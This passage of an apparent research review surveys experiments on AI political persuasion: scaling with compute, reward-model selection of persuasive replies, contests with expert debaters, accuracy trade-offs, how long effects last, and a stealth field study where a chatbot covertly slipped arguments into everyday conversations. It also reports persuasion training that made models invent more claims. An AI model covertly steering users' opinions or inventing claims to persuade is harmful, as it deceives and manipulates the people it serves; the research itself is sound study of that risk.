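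We can only guess what would happen if Republicans and Democrats each came to rely on their own AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison's result suggests that a chatbot known to favour one party might lose about a quarter of its effect on the other party's voters, but it would still persuade them. The larger change would probably come from those voters no longer using it at all. They would then mostly use a chatbot they trusted, and would be easier to move further in the direction they already leaned.

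A trusted chatbot might also be better at correcting people on its own side. A Republican who dismisses ChatGPT on climate change might listen to Arya, which, unlike a Republican politician, can't lose an election for contradicting the party. The geoengineering study gives some reason to expect this, but its messengers were people, and their party made only a small difference to opinions. Researchers could test the idea by giving the same chatbot a conservative name for half the participants and a liberal name for the other half, then having it make identical arguments against beliefs common in each party.

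Politicians can easily discredit a chatbot whose answers they dislike. The chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment argued for the view most economists hold, so people who saw the warnings kept more of their misconceptions. A dishonest persuader can avoid this distrust by hiding its politics and purpose, as the campaign in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment told its chatbot to do. Distrust therefore limits persuaders whose loyalties people know or suspect, including honest ones, more than those who hide them.

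## Do more capable models persuade more, and is the gain levelling off?

Larger models usually persuade people more than smaller ones, but the gain is small. The best estimate is that a model needs about four times as much computing power in training to gain one more point of persuasion. Researchers haven't found a ceiling. How a company trains and instructs a model now matters more than its size. The best AI systems already persuade people more than expert humans do in writing, apparently because they can make more factual claims in the same time.

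### The early prediction of a ceiling

In 2024, Hackenburg and colleagues expected AI persuasion to stop improving soon. They tested single messages of about 150 to 250 words on ten American policy issues, and measured a model's size by its parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved people by 5.8 points, and a tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9. But some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters persuaded about as well as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then the best models, which the researchers assumed to have at least 300 billion.

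The researchers based their prediction on why larger models were more persuasive. They scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Smaller models often failed to meet these criteria, and once the researchers adjusted for the scores, larger models were not clearly more persuasive. The best models already had perfect scores, so making them bigger seemed likely to add little persuasiveness.

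This reasoning applies better to a short message than to a conversation. Any competent writer can fit the main arguments for a policy into 200 words, so extra knowledge adds little. In a conversation, a model also has to answer objections and find new evidence when its first argument fails. The researchers also warned that models trained specifically to persuade might do better than the ones they tested.

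### What ten times the computing power buys

Hackenburg, Tappin and a larger team tested conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o moved people 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 52% further.

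Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Suppose that today's best model moves people by 10 points and that this pattern continues:

| Computing power used in training | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Today's amount | 10.0 |
| 10 times as much | 11.6 |
| 100 times as much | 13.2 |
| 1,000 times as much | 14.8 |

Each row adds the same 1.6 points but takes ten times as much computing power as the row above. An effect of 20 points would take about two million times today's amount. Statisticians call this pattern log-linear because the effect rises in a straight line when each step along the computing-power axis is a tenfold increase. A log-linear trend has no upper limit, but this effect must eventually stop growing because it is measured on a 0 to 100 scale.

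Persuasion can rise steadily over time despite diminishing returns of this kind. If developers quadrupled the computing power they used each year, persuasion would rise by about one point a year on the same line, for as long as they could afford the increases.

This straight line is hard to tell from a curve that flattens. Suppose the first tenfold increase in computing power added 1.6 points, but each later one added only half as much as the one before. The effect would never pass 13.2 points. Yet at 100 times today's computing power it would be 12.4 points, compared with 13.2 on the straight line, and a gap of 0.8 points is difficult to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a flexible curve didn't predict the results significantly better than the straight line, but this is only weak evidence against flattening.

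The evidence is also weakest for the models that matter most, those that companies trained for conversation by their own methods, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Among these, a tenfold increase in computing power added 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The same increase added 1.83 points among open models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way, so that the models differed mainly in scale. The result for the company-trained models is therefore compatible with no gain or with the same gain as in the open models.

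The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that several of the researchers belong to, described the result less carefully in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report presents persuasiveness as rising with scale in both groups of models, although the increase was reliable only in the first.

### Training and instructions matter more than size

The weak trend among company models probably reflects differences in post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a model that has learned from text into a usable assistant. The experiments included two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues treat them as equal in scale and different only in post-training. In a direct comparison, the newer version moved people 3.5 points further, slightly more than a hundredfold increase in computing power would add by the estimate above.

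The researchers also trained models to persuade. Their more successful method used a reward model, a second AI system trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far people would change their minds. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose one. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly what the August 2024 version of GPT-4o achieved. Training models to imitate the 9,000 or so most persuasive conversations added almost nothing.

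The reward model helped company models much less, by about 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models write replies that are more alike, which would give the reward model less variety to choose from.

The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers compared a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven that described a strategy. The best one told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, and it raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Moral reframing, in which the model ties a policy to the listener's values, did worse than the basic instruction.

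That result bears on identity because, if people mainly resist arguments that threaten who they are, an argument built around their own values should persuade them more than a list of facts. But most of the 707 issues probably aren't tied to a group identity, and the models may have been bad at moral reframing, so the result doesn't show that the strategy would fail on climate change or guns.

Combining the best model, training and instructions produced an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the combination's effect was 26.5 points.

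### Does it help to know the listener?

Many people worry about AI tailoring its arguments to each person, but in tests by Hackenburg and colleagues this personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. They tried three methods: giving models each person's initial rating and written reasons, training models on conversations that came with details such as age and party, and giving the reward model the same details.

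Other studies have found different results. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the findings as conflicting and cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information, was more persuasive than humans. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so personalisation can make an appeal less persuasive if the persuader misjudges the recipient.

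Responding to the individual may still help persuade people, even though personal data added only a small benefit. In the British experiments, every chatbot could read and answer what people wrote, whether or not it had information about them beforehand, so the comparison measured only what the advance information added. Costello and colleagues could therefore still be right that believers need answers to their own reasons.

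### The contest with expert humans

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared these systems with skilled human persuaders. They randomly assigned British adults to text conversations on ten policy issues with either a human or an AI, without telling them which. The AIs were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20, all instructed to rely on facts. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

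The researchers tried hard to help the humans. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited the best to compete. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, paid them to prepare for about eight hours, and offered a top prize of £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and about half had held 10,000 or more such conversations.

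| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, saw its instructions, learned how much each of their conversations had persuaded people, and could check what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness of about one point could have been due to chance.

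In the contests with debaters and ordinary people, the researchers estimated each human's effect separately. Even the most persuasive human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect 4 points smaller than the AI's. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group. Some of them had probably been only mildly opposed, so these figures don't mean that half of all firm opponents changed their minds.

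The advantage extended to behaviour, at least when little was at stake. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence, while one with a canvasser raised them by about 7 pence.

The most informative test held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI without those limits produced 294 words almost at once. With the limits, the AI moved people as far as the coached debaters did, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. If the AI's lead had come from a deeper understanding of people, some of it should have remained.

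The contest may still have favoured the AI in some ways. To keep people from passing off AI text as their own, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for an answer. A real campaigner, by contrast, can paste in prepared evidence. All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked with, so a friend or a family doctor might do better.

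### Have newer models pulled ahead?

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The issues were a $15 federal minimum wage and lower college fees for immigrants living in the United States illegally. In the first experiment, in August 2025, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for the lower fees by 20 percentage points on average, while a campaign video of up to a minute raised it by 13.5. The video was much shorter than the conversation, so this compares two campaign methods, not the quality of their arguments.

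In the second experiment, in November 2025, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Half the chatbots had a plain instruction to persuade, and half had the instruction to rely on facts. The table shows the share of people each model won over, in percentage points above the control group:

| Model | Both instructions | Plain | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
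| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude models are the most persuasive and Grok the least. But the ranking depends partly on the instruction, as GPT-5 with the plain instruction was as persuasive as Claude with the instruction to use facts. The instruction to use facts also made GPT-4.1 less persuasive in the first experiment. Every model in the contest with human experts received that instruction, so the contest may have understated how persuasive OpenAI's models could be.

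General ability predicts this ranking poorly. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported that the model scored about 51% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, which was roughly double the score of OpenAI's o3. Yet Grok 4 was usually the least persuasive model in both experiments.

Grok 4 appeared in both experiments, so it can serve as a rough baseline for measuring progress. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 percentage points with Sonnet 4 to 6.0 with Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's models went from 1.0 point behind Grok 4 with GPT-4.1 to 3.8 ahead with GPT-5. These changes suggest that the newer models were more persuasive, but they are small enough that they could be due to chance, and the second experiment used different people and arguments.

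Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's unlabelled chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, moved people by 12.6 points in July 2026. They had chosen 60 issues on which the models in the earlier British experiments had been especially persuasive, with effects from 10.1 to 21.3 points. A large jump in ability might have produced a higher figure. But issues chosen for their large effects tend to show smaller ones when retested, because of regression to the mean, so the comparison can't show that progress has stopped.

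To settle whether the gain is levelling off, researchers would have to include the same old model in every new experiment, test all models on the same issues, and give each model the instructions that make it most persuasive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since these studies, so the figures here don't cover the best current models.

### Why more claims persuade more

When the AI was slowed to human speed, it lost its advantage, and its claim density (the number of fact-checkable claims it made per conversation) fell from about 37 to about 12. People rated the slowed version about 12 points lower both on its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only about 7 points lower on how well it understood them.

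In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, going from 12 claims to 37 should have added 7.5 points, but in the contest it added only 4.2. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect closely followed the logarithm of the number of claims, which accounted for 89% of the variation between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. On a logarithmic pattern, tripling the number of claims always adds the same amount, so going from 12 claims to 36 adds as much as going from 4 to 12, even though it takes three times as many new claims.

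The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching raised the debaters' average by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, so they still made fewer than five per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and only tied with them. The debaters must have persuaded people more per claim, perhaps because they chose better claims.

Another reason for doubt is that when Chen and colleagues had an AI rate each conversation for its use of explicit sources and numbers, higher ratings didn't go with larger changes of opinion. Calls to action, such as urging someone to phone their representative, did go with larger changes, but a chatbot may make them only after someone has started to agree, so the change of opinion may have prompted the call to action. The ratings also measured how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the chatbot made. The experiment with the slowed AI is better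 evidence because the researchers assigned people to it at random, though its replies differed in speed and length as well as in the number of claims.

### Do more persuasive models tell more falsehoods?

The methods that made models more persuasive in 2025 also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, that share fell from 78% to 62% when the model was instructed to use facts. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the AI made 22 claims per conversation. About 30% of these were inaccurate, or between six and seven per conversation, compared with about one for the average version.

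The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making so many claims.

But falsehoods didn't make the AI less persuasive either. In the contest with human experts, people's suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false. An AI persuader is therefore under little pressure to be accurate unless its developer or operator requires it.

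Training models to persuade can make them invent more claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded small models only for changing the beliefs of simulated listeners. When the listeners were stubborn, the models went from about one invented claim per conversation to more than six. The listeners were AI systems, so the experiment doesn't show that the invented claims would persuade people. It does suggest that training a model on people with entrenched beliefs, and rewarding it only for changing their minds, may make it lie more.

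The trade-off may not hold for newer models. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the same factual instruction in 2026, and a similar automated check rated 95.7% of GPT-5.6-terra's claims as accurate. They note that it made nearly three times as many claims per message as the average in the earlier experiments, but that average includes weaker models and other instructions. With the factual instruction, GPT-4o had made more than 25 claims per conversation, while GPT-5.6-terra made about eight in shorter conversations. The newer model was far more accurate, but nobody has shown that it would stay that accurate if it made 25 or 37 claims.

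### Could human reading set the limit?

Hackenburg and colleagues name three things that might hold back further gains: the cost of computing power, psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded, and people's willingness to sit through long political conversations. If claim density drives persuasion, reading speed may be another limit, but this is an inference from the contest's figures that no experiment has tested directly.

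Reading speed limits how many claims a person can take in during a conversation, even if a better model writes the text instantly. At full speed, the AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take eight minutes of a typical 14-minute conversation. On the logarithmic pattern, another gain of about 4 points would take three times as many claims, or about 110. At the same number of words per claim, those would take 24 minutes to read, and the next gain of 4 points would take more than an hour of reading.

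Tighter writing would help up to a point. The slowed AI used about 29 words per claim, and about 52 at full speed. At 29 words each, 110 claims would take less than 14 minutes to read, but that would leave no time to think or reply. Costello and colleagues found that conspiracy believers changed their minds just as much when the AI wrote half as many words and made a third fewer claims. If persuasion follows the logarithmic pattern, cutting a third of the claims should reduce the effect by only one or two points, too little for their experiment to detect.

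Whether reading limits persuasion depends on why the number of claims matters, which Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't determine. Each claim may persuade people a little, in which case they have to read them all. A long list may simply look like a strong case, even to people who skim it. Or each claim may be another chance to find the argument that matters to a particular person, in which case a better persuader could choose that argument first and need fewer words.

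Using a reward model to choose replies made open models 2.3 points more persuasive while adding only about one claim per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claim would explain less than half a point of that. Most of the gain must have come from something else about the chosen replies, and a model that learned to write such replies could keep becoming more persuasive without giving people more to read.

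## Do the effects last, and do they add up with repetition?

Most of AI's effect on people's political opinions fades within months, though a small part may last much longer. Its effect on belief in conspiracy theories showed no sign of fading over two months. No experiment has properly tested whether the effects of repeated AI persuasion add up, so we have only calculations and indirect evidence.

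### What the follow-ups found

Researchers have gone back to participants after several kinds of conversation:

| What the AI tried to change | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on British policies (GPT-4o) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Opinions on British policies (six newer and older models) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Donations to charity | 4½ months | None detectable |
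| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Moral judgements | 2 weeks | All |
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | All |

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again one month after conversations with GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the immediate effect remained on a set of ten issues, and 42% on a much wider set.

The longest follow-up is from the contest with expert humans. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited back everyone whom the AIs and the humans had tried to persuade. Just over two thirds of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 people, rated the policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the AI's effect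 faded faster than the humans'. They had some reason to expect it would, because the AI's long, rapid messages left people less time to examine each claim, and opinions formed without much thought tend not to last.

People who had been asked to donate to Save the Children received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and chose again how much to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

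In the first experiment of their 2024 paper, by contrast, Costello and colleagues found that conspiracy beliefs stayed lower after a conversation with AI. Participants rated their theory again after ten days and after two months. At two months, average belief was within 0.03 points of where the conversation had left it, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points, about three quarters of the original 16.8. These figures predate the correction to the paper, but Costello and colleagues still report in the corrected version that the effect remained after two months.

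*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chatbot's influence grew stronger over two weeks. In the study, 53 young people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness when it was below. Among the 47 people who came back, ratings of the acts for which it had urged leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later.

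But over the same two weeks, the ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot also fell by 0.17 points, so the effect relative to those ratings was 0.47 points both times. Where the chatbot had argued for strictness, ratings rose a little further, from 4.44 to 4.67, but this comparison included only 26 people and the rise could easily be due to chance. The effect therefore lasted two weeks, but there is no good evidence that it grew.

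*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) also found no fading over two weeks. Its 400 participants answered questions about intellectual humility, roughly a willingness to accept that one's beliefs may be wrong. The effect of the conversation was almost identical at the start and end of that period, but the margin of error was about half the size of the effect, so up to half the effect could have faded.

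### Why policy opinions fade faster than conspiracy beliefs

The timing of the follow-ups explains some of these differences. An effect that looks intact after two weeks may be mostly gone after ten months, and nobody has followed conspiracy believers for that long. But timing can't explain why the effect on policy views shrank by more than half in one month, while the effect on conspiracy beliefs barely shrank in two. Attrition, the loss of participants between surveys, can't easily explain it either, because three quarters of the effect remains even under the most pessimistic assumption about the conspiracy believers who dropped out.

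A more likely reason is that most of the evidence about a false conspiracy theory is on one side, while policies have serious arguments on both. Someone who has learned why the flag on the Moon seemed to wave is unlikely to come across a good reason to change their mind back. But someone a chatbot has persuaded to support a tax will probably hear the case against it from the news or friends in the following months. Some of what looks like forgetting may therefore be other people persuading them back. Researchers could check this by asking people at the follow-up what they remember of the conversation and what they have heard about the subject since.

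Another difference is that the conspiracy chatbot responded to the believers' own reasons, while the policy chatbots mostly supplied new facts. People who forget those facts lose the grounds for their new opinion, but a believer may remember that a favourite piece of evidence was bad even after forgetting exactly how the chatbot rebutted it.

How researchers measured belief may matter too. Conspiracy believers rated a sentence that summed up their own theory, so some may have remembered conceding the point and wanted to be consistent. This probably isn't the main explanation, because the conversation also reduced belief in other conspiracy theories, which the AI hadn't discussed. People had much less reason to stay consistent about these. Among the other theories that people had believed at the start, belief fell by 6.1 points relative to the control group and was still 5.3 points lower after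 two months.

The lost effect on donations suggests that effects on actions may change over time differently from effects on opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI models and types of conversation. The combinations that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that changed behaviour most. In a second experiment, giving people many facts about an issue was one of the best ways to change their attitudes and the worst way to change their behaviour. How long an opinion lasts may therefore be a poor guide to how long people stay willing to act on it. Fading also matters less for an action that only has to happen once, such as casting a vote, if the persuader can choose when to have the conversation.

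### What if people have the same kind of conversation every month?

Suppose each conversation moves a person by d points, and a share r of the total change survives until the next one. After the first conversation the total is d. After the second it is d + rd, and after the third it is d + rd + r²d. Each new term is smaller than the one before, so the total never passes a limit:

limit = d ÷ (1 − r)

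If a conversation shifts people's views by 10 points and 40% of any shift remains a month later, the total shift after each monthly conversation would be 10, 14, 15.6 and then 16.2 points, levelling off near 17. From then on, it would fall to about 7 points before each new conversation and return to about 17 after it, even if the conversations continued for years.

This limit depends heavily on how often people have the conversations. At the same rate of fading, about 80% of the effect would remain after a week, so the total effect of weekly conversations would level off at nearly 50 points.

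That figure is probably much too high, because the model assumes that every conversation works as well as the first. A chatbot that repeats itself tells people nothing new, like the climate study that Kahan's Ron had already read. In the extreme case, each later conversation only reminds people of what they have forgotten, which brings the total back to 10 points but never higher.

The little evidence available suggests that repetition becomes less effective. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked people's positions through long discussions with a language model and found that people changed their minds less often as a discussion went on. Velez and colleagues found no clear growth in the effect over eight weeks of stealth persuasion. But more turns in one discussion differ from a new conversation a month later, when people have forgotten some of the arguments and the chatbot may have new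 ones.

### A small part that doesn't fade

It is also doubtful that people lose the same share of the effect every month. If they kept 40% each month, the 12.9 points in the contest would have shrunk to about 0.001 points after ten months. Even after five months, the shortest gap in that follow-up, only 0.13 points would have been left, well below the bottom of the range that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated.

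If the effect shrank by a constant share each month and 14% remained after ten months, about 82% would have remained after one month, twice what the earlier experiments found. The two follow-ups used different models, issues and participants, which may explain some of the gap. But the simplest explanation is that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part fades slowly or not at all.

This small part can matter more than the rest if people have many conversations. Suppose that, of the 10 points from each conversation, 1.4 never fade, and that people keep about 30% of the other 8.6 each month. This matches both follow-ups, with 40% of the effect left after one month and 14% after ten. The table compares it with the simpler model:

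| Number of monthly conversations | Total if everything fades at the same rate (points) | Total if 1.4 points of each conversation never fade (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 16.6 | 20.7 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 29.1 |
| 24 | 16.7 | 45.9 |

After two conversations the models give the same total, but after two years one total is nearly three times the other. In the second model, only the end of the scale limits the total. Each conversation adds the same permanent 1.4 points, so the effects add up but don't compound.

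These totals are illustrations rather than forecasts. The interval for the ten-month result runs from 3% to 26% of the original effect, so a conversation with a 10-point effect could have a permanent effect of 0.3 to 2.6 points. A year of monthly conversations would then add up to between 4 and 31 points.

Nobody knows whether this part is permanent, either. The two follow-up results are equally consistent with 2.5 points of each conversation's effect halving every year and the rest fading within a few months. In that case, the total would be about 32 points after one year and 43 after two, and would level off at about 54. A follow-up would have to last several years to distinguish this slow fading from a permanent change.

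The averages also don't show whether everyone keeps a little of the change or a few people keep all of it while the rest return to their old views. In the second case, talking again to the people who had changed for good would add little, and the total effect would stop growing once the persuader had won over everyone open to lasting change.

Opposition changes the result even more. If an equally skilled rival chatbot argued the other way in alternate months, people in the simple model would swing between about 7 points on one side and 7 on the other, and any permanent parts would cancel out. One experiment supports the idea that later persuasion can undo earlier persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued people into conspiracy theories they were unsure about, and corrections afterwards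 reversed the effect. So a long campaign would gain most on subjects where people rarely hear the other side.

### What true compounding would need

For persuasion to compound, earlier conversations would have to make later ones more effective, or make the change keep growing by itself.

Growing trust could make each conversation more persuasive than the last. If each were 10% more persuasive than the one before, with 40% monthly retention and no permanent effect, the total after twelve conversations would be about 45 points instead of 17, and it would still be accelerating. Costello and colleagues found that AI persuades people more easily when they trust AI more, but this difference between people doesn't show that someone who comes to trust a chatbot more will then become easier to persuade.

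Changes in friendships or media habits could make more of the effect last. If someone who stops believing a conspiracy theory also stops following the accounts that promote it, they will hear fewer arguments for going back. If this raised monthly retention from 40% to 80%, the limit would rise from 17 points to 50. If people kept everything (r = 1), there would be no limit, but each conversation would still add only 10 points. The total would grow faster and faster only if r were greater than 1, meaning that people kept moving in the same direction after the conversation ended, perhaps because new friends carried on persuading them.

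The follow-ups provide some evidence that a single conversation doesn't usually lead people to new friends and sources that push them further. If it did, the average effect should have been larger at the follow-up than on the day of the conversation. But belief in conspiracy theories stayed level for two months, and opinions on policies moved back. The effect might still grow after many conversations, or after one that leads someone to join a group.

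The third possibility is that the person's identity changes. If someone left their group and joined one that held the opposite belief, identity-protective reasoning would make the change last, because they would now resist arguments for going back. So persuasion that works against someone's identity might progress slowly at first but produce unusually lasting gains.

Evidence for such changes is slight. After talking with the AI, conspiracy believers were more inclined to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory, but Costello and colleagues found no clear drop in their willingness to join protests in support of it. Few had been willing to protest beforehand, so that number couldn't have fallen much. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone actually unfollowed an account or lost touch with a fellow believer.

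### What happens when people keep talking to a chatbot?

Studies of repeated use have found signs of growing trust, but they haven't connected it to persuasion. In the largest, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations with one group, had a second group's answers to a long questionnaire, and started afresh each day with the third.

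As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice, though the daily increases were small. Feelings of closeness grew just as fast when the chatbot remembered nothing, so repeated use seems to have mattered more than personal knowledge.

People also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except in the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire answers. If people turn to a chatbot instead of friends who might disagree with it, its influence could last longer. But everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so a week of thinking about relationship problems, rather than the chatbot, could have caused some of these changes. The analysis also left out the tenth of participants who dropped out, and they may have liked the chatbot less.

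More importantly, the chatbot wasn't trying to change anyone's opinion. People easily warm to a chatbot that helps with a personal problem, but they may react differently to one that keeps telling them they are wrong. In Costello and colleagues' experiment on promoting conspiracies, people the chatbot had argued into a theory reported more trust in AI than people it had argued out of one. If that pattern holds over many conversations, trust might build faster for a chatbot that misleads people than for one that corrects them.

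Using a chatbot could also make people easier to persuade if they become worse at spotting falsehoods unaided and so have to rely on it more. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge news items as real or fake over a month. A chatbot discussed each item with them and tried to change their minds when they were wrong. Their accuracy improved by 21% with its help. But when they judged new items by themselves straight after these discussions, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start.

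However, this is weak evidence of dependence. When people judged items before talking with the chatbot, their accuracy didn't change significantly over the month, so they may have been tired or less careful after the discussions rather than less able. The sample was also small, and all participants used the chatbot.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing repetition. It is a dataset of conversations with 770 Italian adults, each of whom talked with the same model once a week for four weeks about the same subject, which was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. The researchers measured trust in language models before each conversation and asked afterwards how much the conversation had changed the person's opinion.

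These data can show whether trust rises from week to week, but not whether persuasion adds up. Everyone discussed one of the subjects with an AI, so there is no control group. Participants also had to judge how much their own opinions had changed, which they may do badly. The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in people's arguments, not to argue for a position. Only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final dataset. If those who distrusted the chatbot dropped out, average trust would rise even if no individual's trust had changed.

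### What researchers still have to test

No controlled study has had an AI openly argue the same case to the same people month after month, so researchers don't know whether a fifth conversation works as well as the first, or whether people forget less after each one. They also haven't tested whether trust built up through ordinary use makes people easier to persuade, or whether persuasion by AI leads anyone to change their friends, news sources or groups. The retention figures are all averages across participants, so they don't show whether people return more quickly to beliefs that their friends share.

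One experiment could answer several of these questions. Researchers would randomly assign people to have no persuasive conversations, one, or twelve at monthly intervals, and would give half of the twelve-conversation group new arguments each time. If each conversation moved people by 10 points at first, the models here predict different totals after the twelfth: about 10 points if repetition only reminds people of what they have forgotten, 17 if everything fades at a constant rate, 29 if a small part of each change is permanent, and 45 if growing trust makes each conversation 10% more persuasive than the last. A survey a year later would show how much of the total had lasted.

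## How much does AI persuade people in ordinary use?

In ordinary use, AI seems to change political opinions very little. The best evidence is an eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot inserted arguments into everyday conversations. About half of the people it was supposed to persuade never received a proper argument, and the others received two or three short ones on average. The difficulty of delivering arguments limits what a chatbot can do unnoticed, but it has little to do with identity.

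### The stealth experiment

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball. Velez and colleagues wanted to know how far a company could change its users' opinions by doing something similar more subtly.

They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice conversations and a phone app. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless people switched to Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, they paid participants to complete tasks such as planning a trip, so that people would get used to the service. They then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for the next eight weeks:

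| Group | People | Effect on attitudes (SD) | Votes won on the ballot question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 1,106 | – | – |
| Chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of basic income | 1,422 | 0.034 | 1 |
| Ordinary chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation about basic income | 632 | 0.36 | 21 |

The hidden instructions told the chatbot to add one or two sentences for or against basic income in conversations about jobs, money, taxes and similar subjects, at most once per conversation. Another AI model checked whether each addition sounded forced, and the system deleted closing paragraphs that failed the check. The researchers paid every participant $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

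The effect of the stealth arguments was barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.069 SD. On the ballot question, the interval ran from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so the stealth arguments may have won no votes. The interval for the open conversation was 17 to 25 points.

### Why eight weeks achieved so little

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had not seen the subject. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics, which raised the share who had seen it to 60%. They estimate that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

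Some of these mentions were too hedged to count as arguments. Arguments against basic income, for example, often began by granting its benefits. Assignment to the stealth group raised people's chance of receiving at least one argument for the intended side by only 51 percentage points. If the hidden instructions affected nobody else, the effect on those who received an argument was:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

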